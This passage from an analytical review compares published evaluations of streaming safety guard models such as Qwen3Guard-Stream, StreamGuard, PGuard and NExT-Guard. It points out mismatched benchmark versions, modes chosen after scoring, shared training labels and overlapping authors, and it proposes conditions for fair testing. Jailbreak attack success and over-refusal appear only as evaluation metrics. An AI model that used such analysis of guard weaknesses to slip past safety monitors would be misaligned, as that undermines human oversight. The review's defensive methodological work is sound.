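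The comparison in *NExT-Guard* looks more doubtful. *NExT-Guard* reports 88.8 on SafeRLHF for its own guard and 61.7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A score of 88.8 would be normal for the easier version of the set, and 61.7 for the harder one, on which no guard in the Qwen team's report exceeded 70.5. The 61.7 is also exactly what the Qwen team reported for its smallest streaming guard in loose mode, though *NExT-Guard* assigns it to the largest. If *NExT-Guard* tested its own guard on the easier version and copied the Qwen score from the harder one, its lead on answers, which comes entirely from this set, would disappear. Confirming this suspicion would require the test files.

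Other test set names are ambiguous too. On ToxicChat's prompts, all four guards scored 4 to 6 points lower in the PGuard team's re-run, which again suggests a different version. The "Qwen3Guard test set" has several parts. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 83.6 on the part with reasoning traces and 95.9 on the 813 ordinary answers that Kavumba and colleagues used. *PGuard* reports a score of 80.3 for it without naming the part.

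### How the mix of answers changed PolyGuard's score

On XSTest, the four guards moved by very different amounts. PolyGuard fell from 63.4 to 34.9, while Qwen3Guard-Stream rose slightly.

The PGuard team's false-positive rates on XSTest are all consistent with a set of about 2,100 harmless answers, while the rates that Yu and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues reported are consistent with 368. The PGuard team therefore seems to have used a much larger collection of answers to XSTest's prompts, with a smaller share of harmful ones.

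That alone could have halved PolyGuard's score. In the PGuard team's test, PolyGuard flagged 21.75% of the harmless answers. The example below assumes that it flagged the same share on both sets and caught 87% of the harmful answers on each. The numbers of harmful answers are also assumed, since neither paper gives them.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 2,100 | 368 |
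| Harmful answers (assumed) | 150 | 90 |
| Harmful answers caught | 130 | 78 |
| False alarms | 457 | 80 |
| F1 | 35.3 | 62.9 |
| F1 in the papers | 34.9 | 63.4 |

The same behavior would produce scores close to both published F1 scores, so PolyGuard may have behaved the same way in both tests. The low score therefore doesn't show that the earlier one was inflated. PolyGuard still has a problem with false alarms on XSTest, which the false-positive rate measures more directly than either F1 score.

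The mix can't be the only difference, though, because Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.76% of the harmless answers in the larger set but 4.6% of those in the test by Kavumba and colleagues. The larger set may contain more plain refusals or other answers that are easy for this guard to classify.

Even the 4.6% is a little uncertain, because Kavumba and colleagues may have swapped two results. They ran Qwen's official code and reported a false-positive rate of 4.6% in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode. Loose mode can only flag answers that strict mode also flags, so its rate shouldn't be higher. Swapping the results back would give F1 scores of 88.0 in strict mode and 88.9 in loose mode, close to the Qwen team's 87.5 and 88.9. The strict-mode rate would then be 5.4%, and StreamGuard's 4.5% would compare slightly better. However, the difference between 4.6% and 5.4% is only three of the 368 answers.

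### Choosing the mode after seeing the scores

The Qwen team averaged each guard's scores across test sets, using the better of its strict-mode and loose-mode scores on each one. The table shows this calculation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on prompts, using the scores in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Prompt set | Strict | Loose | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 75.3 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
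| OpenAI Moderation | 74.0 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Aegis | 85.7 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| HarmBench | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| WildGuard's test set | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Sum | 607.0 | 598.3 | 618.1 |
| Average (sum ÷ 7) | 86.7 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Loose mode scores higher than strict mode only on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Using the loose-mode scores for those two benchmarks adds 11.1 points to the strict-mode sum and raises the average from 86.7 to 88.3. Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard's average of 88.2 with the strict-mode average of 86.7, a lead of 1.5 points that would disappear against 88.3. The strict-mode average is the fairer comparison here because StreamGuard used a single setting throughout.

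How the mode is chosen determines whether the full-response version of Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard ranks first. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 with the better mode for each test set, but only 86.2 with strict mode on every set and 86.3 with loose mode. PolyGuard, which has no such modes, averages 87.0.

The Qwen team chose the mode for each test set after scoring the test, but an operator has to choose before knowing which requests will be harmful. The team could have made the choice using a separate sample from each set. Its argument for having two modes is reasonable, since some test sets have stricter policies than others and an operator who knows their own policy can choose the mode that suits it.

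In the team's own experiment, the "controversial" label made the 4-billion-parameter guard more adaptable, but raised its average score only when the better mode was used for each prompt set. Without the label, the guard averaged 85.8 on the seven sets. With it, the guard averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set.

*PGuard* has the opposite bias, because it kept Qwen3Guard in strict mode on every set but tuned PGuard's own thresholds for each harm category on held-out data. PGuard's best average on six prompt sets was 83.6, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 81.4 for the full-response version. Using the Qwen team's loose-mode scores for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation would raise the two Qwen averages to about 86 and 87. That would again mean choosing the mode after seeing the scores, but it shows that PGuard's narrow lead on prompts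 means little.

None of this matters much for answers. There, Qwen3Guard-Stream's average is 80.9 in strict mode and 81.1 with the better mode for each set.

### SCM and NExT-Guard outside their own papers

In the PGuard team's re-run, SCM scored 97.3 on FineHarm, its own dataset, close to the 97.16 that Li and colleagues reported for harmful answers. But it averaged 78.2 over all eight answer sets, and 75.4 without FineHarm.

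FineHarm is easy for any good guard, so SCM's score on it doesn't show that SCM had simply learned the dataset's peculiarities. WildGuard scored 99.1 on the same set, PolyGuard 98.3, and even the lowest of the six external guards, Qwen3Guard-Stream, 96.0. The set may be easy because Li and colleagues removed so many borderline answers. WildGuard may have had an extra advantage, since most of FineHarm's answers came from the dataset behind WildGuard.

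The re-run therefore confirms SCM's published score but shows that it is much weaker evidence of SCM's quality than it seemed. SCM looked exceptional in its own paper partly because Li and colleagues compared it with weaker tools. The re-run doesn't discredit their finding that training on token labels helps a guard classify partial answers, because they tested that with classifiers built from the same models and data.

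NExT-Guard's results changed even more. It averaged 84.3 on three sets of answers in its own paper and 63.4 on eight in the re-run. However, the 84.3 comes from the hidden states of the full-response Qwen3Guard, and the 63.4 from those of the ordinary Qwen3-8B. It is better to compare the 63.4 with the original paper's Qwen3-8B scores, which were roughly 80 to 85 on each of three datasets.

Most of the remaining gap comes from three sets. In the re-run, NExT-Guard scored 54.6 on S-Eval, 40.4 on WildGuard's data and 17.9 on XSTest. On BeaverTails, the Qwen3Guard test set, FineHarm, SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0, it scored between 74.5 and 84.9, not far from the original results.

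NExT-Guard had a false-positive rate of 58.40% on XSTest, or more than 1,200 false alarms in a set of 2,100. The PGuard team had to choose the threshold itself, which may explain the high rate. But at the same threshold, the guard flagged only 0.43% of the answers to Alpaca's everyday instructions. Since the XSTest false alarms came from harmless text about dangerous subjects, the guard may be detecting the subject more than the harm.

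The 63.4 is therefore weak evidence of the best score NExT-Guard could get, but better evidence of the score an operator would get by setting it up from the paper alone.

### Figures that disagree within one paper

In Wang and colleagues' comparison of larger models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream has an average attack success rate of 17.88%, which matches neither main result (23.95% with GPT-4o and 15.93% with DeepSeek-R1). Mixing results from the two protected models could produce 17.88%, but not the comparison's over-refusal rate of 16.73%, which is higher than both main results (11.41% and 11.27%).

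The paper's appendix doesn't explain the difference. The team may have treated "controversial" as unsafe in one test and safe in the other. A stricter setting should lower the attack success rate and raise over-refusal, and the figures differ from the main results with GPT-4o in both of these ways. The paper also describes two attack methods without giving results for them. Including those methods would change the attack success rate but not over-refusal.

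A second inconsistency affects guards that read only the prompt. The paper lists 768 OverBench prompts for each protected model. YuFeng-XGuard, one of these guards, had an over-refusal rate of 26.17% with GPT-4o and 5.46% with DeepSeek-R1. If the prompts were the same, the guard should have blocked about the same number both times. GPT-4o's own refusals can't explain the gap, because another system had a rate of only 5.59% with GPT-4o on the same set. The team may have used different prompts for the two models, but the paper doesn't mention it.

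FreoStream also gives conflicting temperatures for its verifier, 1.0 in the main text and 0.0 in the appendix. Temperature controls how random the verifier's output is.

These problems make it unsafe to claim that the small FreoStream beats the large Qwen3Guard-Stream by any particular margin. They matter less for comparisons within a single table. In the comparison of larger models, FreoStream's method cut the 8-billion-parameter guard's over-refusal rate from 16.73% to 6.92% and more than halved its attack success rate. Both improvements are large, and the team presumably measured the guard the same way before and after.

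Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a smaller inconsistency of this kind. Its main results give the 4-billion-parameter full-response guard a score of 85.6 on WildGuard's prompts, but a later table gives 88.4 for the same finished model.

### Shared labels and shared authors

Some guards were trained using the same systems they compete with. Kavumba and colleagues used the full-response Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, to score the rollouts they used to train StreamGuard. Wang and colleagues built FreoStream on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and took its token labels from the largest.

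Qwen3Guard-Stream also got its token labels with the help of the full-response version, so it and StreamGuard were in effect trained from the same guard. On six sets of answers, the full-response version averages 83.6 in strict mode, StreamGuard 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4. StreamGuard's method may be a better way to turn a full-response guard into a streaming one.

Other teams wrote the test labels, so the shared training labels don't invalidate StreamGuard's lead. But they do mean that StreamGuard's results aren't independent support for Qwen3Guard's definition of harm. If the teacher misses some kind of harm, both students may miss it too, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. FreoStream's training labels have the same weakness, although FreoStream stopped more jailbreaks than the guard that labeled its data.

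The Qwen team guarded against this problem in a different experiment. It trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, with the full-response Qwen3Guard's verdicts as part of the reward, then had two other models judge the chat model's answers. Qwen3-235B rated 47.5% of the answers safe before training and 86.5% after. WildGuard rated 64.7% safe before and 98.1% after. The improvement was large under both judges, but their ratings of the original model differed by 17 points. Attack success rates from papers with different judges could easily differ by as much.

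Guards and benchmarks can share contributors as well as labels. Seven of the 14 people credited on *PGuard* also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, and four of those seven, including PGuard's corresponding author, also worked on S-Eval. The next table shows how much S-Eval affects the PGuard team's ranking on answers.

| Guard | F1, S-Eval | Average, all eight sets | Average without S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
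| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 91.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, full-response (8 billion) | 78.5 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| PGuard, recurrent, with Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | 63.3 | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| WildGuard | 42.9 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

Without S-Eval, PGuard loses its 3-point lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream, and WildGuard moves from 4.4 points behind PGuard to 1.4 points ahead. S-Eval was written partly by people whose own work is being ranked, so a ranking that depends so much on it needs support from other test sets. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly. Outside guards can do well on the team's material, since the full-response Qwen3Guard ties with YuFeng-XGuard at 90.6 on S-Eval's ordinary prompts.

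### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would hold constant everything except the guard:

1. **Same items.** The testers publish the exact prompts, answers and labels, so that nobody has to guess which SafeRLHF they used. No guard has trained on any of them.
2. **Same protected model.** One model answers every prompt once, with no guard, and all the guards judge those answers. Developers of native guards fit them to that model. In *PGuard*, the native guard SIREN reads Llama-3.1-8B and PGuard reads Qwen models, so the comparison partly measures the models.
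3. **Same false-positive rate.** On a separate set of harmless answers, the testers adjust each guard until it stops the same share, such as 1%. Qwen3Guard-Stream gives probabilities as well as labels, so they could set a threshold for it instead of choosing between two modes.
4. **Same attacks.** Every guard faces the same attack methods, including some that none of the developers used for training.
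5. **An undefended baseline.** The testers report how many attacks succeed with no guard, and how many harmless requests the model itself refuses.
6. **An independent judge.** People label at least a sample of the answers, and the automated judge comes from outside the families of guards in the test.

Suppose 500 attacks produce 400 harmful answers when the model has no guard. At the same false-positive rate, guard A stops 340 of those answers and guard B stops 300. Guard A therefore stops 85% of the harmful answers and leaves an attack success rate of 12% (60 of 500), while guard B stops 75% and leaves a rate of 20% (100 of 500). If a paper doesn't report the 400, readers know only the attack success rates, which depend heavily on the protected model.

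Meeting the third condition takes more data than most teams have used. If a guard flags 17 of 368 harmless answers, its measured false-positive rate is 4.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.3%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take around 9,500 harmless answers.

The next table compares three of the published tests with these conditions.

| Test | Same items for all guards | Same protected model | Similar false-positive rates | Undefended baseline |
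|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PGuard*, answers | Yes | No, for native guards | No, from 0.31% to 44.13% on difficult answers | Not applicable, stored answers |
| Kavumba and colleagues, answers | Yes, if the splits match | Not needed, the guards read only text | Roughly, for the largest guards on XSTest | Not applicable, stored answers |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | Mostly | Yes | No, over-refusal from 7.20% to 28.37% with GPT-4o | No |

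The missing baseline would be the easiest to add, because Wang and colleagues already had the unguarded answers and a judge. WildGuard's developers had reported one in 2024.
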